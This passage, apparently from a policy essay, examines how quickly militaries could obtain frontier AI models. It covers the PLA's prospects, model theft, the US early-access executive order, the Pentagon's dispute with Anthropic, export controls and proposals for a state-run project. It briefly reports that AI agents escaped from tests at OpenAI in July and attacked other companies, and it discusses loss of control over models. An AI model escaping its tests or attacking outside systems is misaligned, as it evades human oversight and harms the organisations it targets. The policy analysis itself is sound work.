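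The PLA could still be the first to lose control, despite a delay of several months. If the risk is 1 percent a month, the figure invented earlier, the leading lab would have only about a 7 percent chance of losing control of a new model before the PLA was running an equivalent. The PLA might also lose control with a much weaker model. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA hopes that AI advice will make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. Officers who doubt their own judgement may be the least likely to overrule an AI, which could lead to the passive kind of loss of control.

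### If Chinese labs took the lead or stole a model

If a Chinese lab overtook the American ones, the frontier gap would disappear and only the army gap would separate the PLA from the world's best model. The dangerous capability would still exist first in a company, but the state could order the company to hand over the model as soon as training ended. The lab and the army might then start using it at the same time, in which case premise 4 would fail. Foreigners would probably learn less about any incidents than they have about those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

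A general lead in AI looks difficult for China while it remains years behind in making advanced chips. A lead in one dangerous ability, such as hacking, is easier to imagine because it would take a smaller advance.

Stealing an American model's weights would be quicker. When American politicians speak of theft, they often mean distillation. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), said in April that China was trying to steal AI models because it was behind, and called for a law to restrict distillation. Stolen weights would be far more valuable than the copied answers used in distillation, because the thief would have the entire model, including abilities that its maker blocks for customers. Running the model would also take far fewer chips than training it did.

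If a PLA cyber unit carried out the theft, the PLA could have the model before any Chinese lab did. The American lab would still have had it first, and the PLA would have to steal again to keep up. But if the stolen model were like Anthropic's Model 2, the PLA could be running a stronger model than any the Pentagon can buy.

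## Government control over AI companies

China's government can order a company to help its army. The US government has weaker legal powers over frontier labs, but in 2026 it used several of those powers and began to get some new models before the public did. The argument that dangerous capability first exists in civilian labs depends on those labs being separate from the armed forces, which becomes less clear as the government takes more control.

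Political scientists call this process securitization. *Security*, the 1998 book by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde that made the term standard, described it as a kind of persuasion. A leader presents something as a threat to survival, and if the audience agrees, the leader can take emergency measures that ordinary politics would not allow. This section uses the word more practically, to mean that a government comes to treat a civilian activity as a matter of national security and controls it accordingly. Persuasion and control don't always go together. An official can call AI a mortal threat without acting on it, and an agency can gain a lot of influence through a contract that nobody debated.

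### Five degrees of control

Government control over AI companies ranges from contracts, the mildest form because a company can turn down terms it dislikes, to state ownership of the company or its models.

| Degree | What the government gets | Events up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | A service, on terms both sides accept | Awards to four frontier labs (July 2025); agreements with eight firms for classified networks (spring 2026) |
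| Early access | New models before ordinary customers | NSA use of Mythos Preview (April); Commerce Department agreements (May); executive order (June) |
| Security rules | A say in who works on a model, how the company guards it and what it reveals | Undisclosed safety measures (August); request that labs pause some cryptography research (reported in December) |
| Compulsion | The power to stop or punish a company | Action against Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" (February and March); export controls on two of its models (June) |
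| State ownership | Control of the company or its models | Proposals only |

OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-5.6 in June falls between early access and compulsion, because the government requested the delay but did not order it.

The government applied these degrees of control out of order, punishing Anthropic in February, months before it had a general scheme for early access. The degrees also overlap. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* predicts that voluntary arrangements may become conditions of government contracts.

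### Models the government gets first

On 5 May the Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, announced voluntary agreements with several leading developers for access to their models before release, according to the accounting firm EY. President Trump's executive order of 2 June added the security agencies.

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out a voluntary procedure. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides after consulting other officials, based on classified tests of the model's hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence. An earlier draft included a 90-day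 review, which Trump rejected over concerns that it would stifle innovation (Brennan Center, *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy*, 2026).

The tests measure what a model can do to computer networks, so a model could complete the procedure without anyone checking whether it is misaligned. The 30-day period also applies only if a release is planned, so it would not cover Anthropic's Model 2, though the company could choose to show the model to the government.

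Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported in April, citing two sources, that the NSA was using Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given about 40 organisations early access to the model and named only 12 of them. One source said the NSA was among the unnamed organisations, and one said that others in the Defense Department were using the model too. The department was arguing in court at the time that Anthropic's tools endangered national security.

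The April report shows that the NSA started using Mythos Preview well before 9 June, when the public could first buy a model of that class. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. If the NSA got it between then and the end of the month, it had access 40 to 63 days before the public, which is an access lag of minus 63 to minus 40 days. It isn't publicly known whether the NSA ran the model on its own network, as the strict definition of access lag requires, or used it through Anthropic's servers.

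The lab's staff had been using the model widely for six weeks before the announcement, so a negative access lag does not mean the NSA was ahead of the lab.

The June order could reduce even that lead. If it had applied to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had given the government the full 30 days before the April partners, officials would have had the model on 8 March. The access lag would have been minus 93 days. Anthropic used the model internally for 105 days before the general release, so:

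**total gap = 105 − 93 + integration lag = 12 days + integration lag**

Almost all of the army's delay would then come from integration. This is the best case for the army, because the order lets developers restrict how the government uses a model during the review, and an agency that may only test a model can't build it into its operations.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute began over Anthropic's contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and demanded that Anthropic accept such terms by the 27th, and that Anthropic refused on the 26th.

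In response, the government did much more than cancel a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Trump and Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, told every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work. The label lets the government exclude suppliers that might, for example, spy on it or sabotage its systems.

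The Pentagon had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and they reached opposite results.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press. She described the government's evidence as "slim". Her order permanently blocks one designation, but according to MeriTalk the Pentagon can still choose another supplier by lawful means.

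On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon can therefore still keep Claude out of its systems, and by September it had moved nearly all its classified work to other models.

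CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling allows more kinds of conduct to make a company a supply chain risk. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, but its concern is reasonable, because Anthropic was designated a risk for openly declining a customer's terms. Congress may settle the matter. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a provision in a pending defence bill that would forbid the government to designate an American company for declining a customer's terms.

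The dispute has had two opposite effects on the labs-first argument. It has moved Anthropic further from the armed forces, most of which can't use its newest models, but it has also shown other labs what can happen if they refuse the government. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government moved against Anthropic.

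### Is early access voluntary?

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreigners from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

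The government's letter did not describe the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The company, which was judging its own product, says it examined the technique and concluded that it revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

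In late June the government allowed Mythos 5 to go to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls, 18 days after imposing them. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic then promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release, and to dedicate research teams to keeping its models in line with government priorities.

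As OpenAI prepared to release GPT-5.6, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government had asked for a staggered release and would be approving access "customer by customer" during the preview, according to The Information. OpenAI opened the preview to a small group on 26 June, and the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, a delay of 12 days.

These events have changed how people read the June order. When the order came out, WilmerHale wrote that developers kept control over the timing of release and that the government had no veto. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the threat of export controls has since created a de facto licensing system. People on the right agree; the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes this outcome as one its writer predicted from the start and considered proved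 by late June.

Just Security argues that an administration can't require permits for AI models unless Congress has given it the power, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. But a company that doubts the government's legal power may prefer a 12-day delay to a lawsuit during which it can't sell its main product. Altman called the delay "bad news" and complied. OpenAI may also have thought the request reasonable, so this one case doesn't show how a lab would respond to a much larger demand, such as ending a training run.

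The rules have become more secret since July, when AI agents escaped from tests at OpenAI and attacked other companies. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported on 5 August that the White House and AI companies were working on undisclosed safety measures, while lawmakers complained of an "ad-hoc" strategy. The administration finished the voluntary framework under the June order at about the same time. It is unclear how much the framework and the undisclosed measures overlap.

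The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says outsiders don't know which models it covers, who may read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute has tested many American models before release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies that have seen the framework are mostly large, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the White House to publish it.

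### Proposals for a state-run project

Some writers expect government control over AI companies to grow much further. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of project to build human-level AI. He thought the companies were more likely to join willingly than to be seized by soldiers, in an arrangement like the Pentagon's with its large contractors, and that a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site.

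Aschenbrenner argued that no start-up could protect its weights from Chinese spies, and that a technology that could decide wars needed a proper chain of command. He also thought that a government with a secure lead over China could slow down for a few months if safety required it, while companies racing each other could not.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. Despite the name, the proposal was closer to government contracting than to government ownership. It would have given AI and cloud companies long contracts and the Pentagon's highest priority for supplies. The commission's report contained little evidence that China was running such a project.

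Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought examined a single Western project later that year and tentatively opposed it. Merging the American labs would end the race among them, but it might also alarm China and intensify the race with that country. Security might improve, but one large project would also be a more attractive target. Their main objection was that a single project would give very few people an enormous amount of power. With several labs, each can expose or outcompete another that abuses its position, and the government can buy from a rival.

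Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang raised a different problem in *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. If the United States openly tried to build AI that would dominate every other country, its rivals might sabotage the project before it was finished, and a giant data centre is hard to hide. This objection also applies to private labs once a foreign government believes they are working for the American state.

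Aschenbrenner wants the state to take charge so that America wins a race, but the calls for state ownership in 2026 have very different motives. Ackerman (2026), a journalist who covers national security, objects to the owners' power. His *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that can't be left to a few very rich owners. When readers took this for a rescue of those owners, he answered in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that he wanted the left to expropriate a dangerous business that was "embedding itself within the Security State".

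The Trump administration has bought shares in private companies, including about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel in 2025. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accuses Republicans of hypocrisy for supporting such purchases. A minority stake gives the government much less control than Ackerman or Aschenbrenner has in mind. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both control and ownership, and observes that every major technological revolution has produced similar demands.

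None of these proposals has become policy. The closest thing to a state project is the Pentagon's planned "strategic training core", which Congress has not funded.

### One lab, one army, one model

If officials worked alongside a lab's staff from the first day a model was in internal use, only the integration lag would remain. If the same team also connected the model to military data, there would be no gap at all. Premise 4, that armies get new models late, would then be false, but the army would not have had the model before the lab. A single organisation would have it, so the question of whether the lab or the military had lost control of it would have no clear answer, just as it makes little sense to ask whether the Manhattan Project's physicists or the Army had the bomb first.

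American labs are still a long way from government control. The companies decide what to train, their own staff use it first, and their engineers can switch it off. So the term "civilian lab" is still clear enough to describe where a dangerous capability first exists and where people would first have to control it. The term has become less clear at release, because government officials now influence which customers get a model and when.

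Most of the government's interventions in 2026 dealt with customers' access to models. The delay to GPT-5.6, like other release delays, kept the model from the public but did not restrict its use inside the company. The request to pause cryptography research is an important exception because it concerned work inside the labs.

Greater state involvement could make that internal period safer. Intelligence agencies know more than any company about foreign spies, and a government could post inspectors inside a lab, as it does at nuclear power plants. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the June order already provides the basis for such a process, because it sets up an official test of when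 a model becomes dangerous, which a compulsory system would need.

However, the government's record on security is mixed. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, and the NSA lost control of its hacking tool EternalBlue. Inspectors also need expertise that the government has been shedding. The Brennan Center notes that CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency that shares responsibility for the new tests, has lost a third of its staff. As a result, more of the work may fall to the NSA.

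Secrecy is the greater worry because the public might never learn of an incident like the July break-in at Hugging Face if it happened inside a classified project, and an employee who reported it to a journalist could go to prison. Other labs could not learn from the failure. Secret oversight could still work if the inspectors were independent of the people running the project and could shut it down, but the June order does not provide for that.

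Control over the release of models also gives a president leverage over AI companies. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration able to block a lab's revenue can extract concessions, perhaps good ones at first and political ones later. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving the newest models to one party before an election and withholding them from the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect while the rules are secret.

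A merged project would also shorten the path to weapons. A government lab with cleared staff would have no contract to negotiate, and could do much of the accreditation and integration during training. Hacking might require hardly any integration, since a model can be used as a weapon once it has a network connection and a target. Nobody would be in a position to refuse, as Anthropic was. The limits Anthropic demanded on surveillance and autonomous weapons were contract terms, so in a state project they would disappear unless Congress wrote them into law.

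State control can be civilian rather than military. After the Second World War, Congress transferred the nuclear programme from the Army to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, which at first kept the bombs out of military hands. During the 1950s, presidents handed most of the weapons to the armed forces. The June order starts with less separation between civilian and military control, because the director of the NSA, an agency inside the Pentagon, decides which AI models are covered. That director has traditionally also commanded the US military's hacking force.
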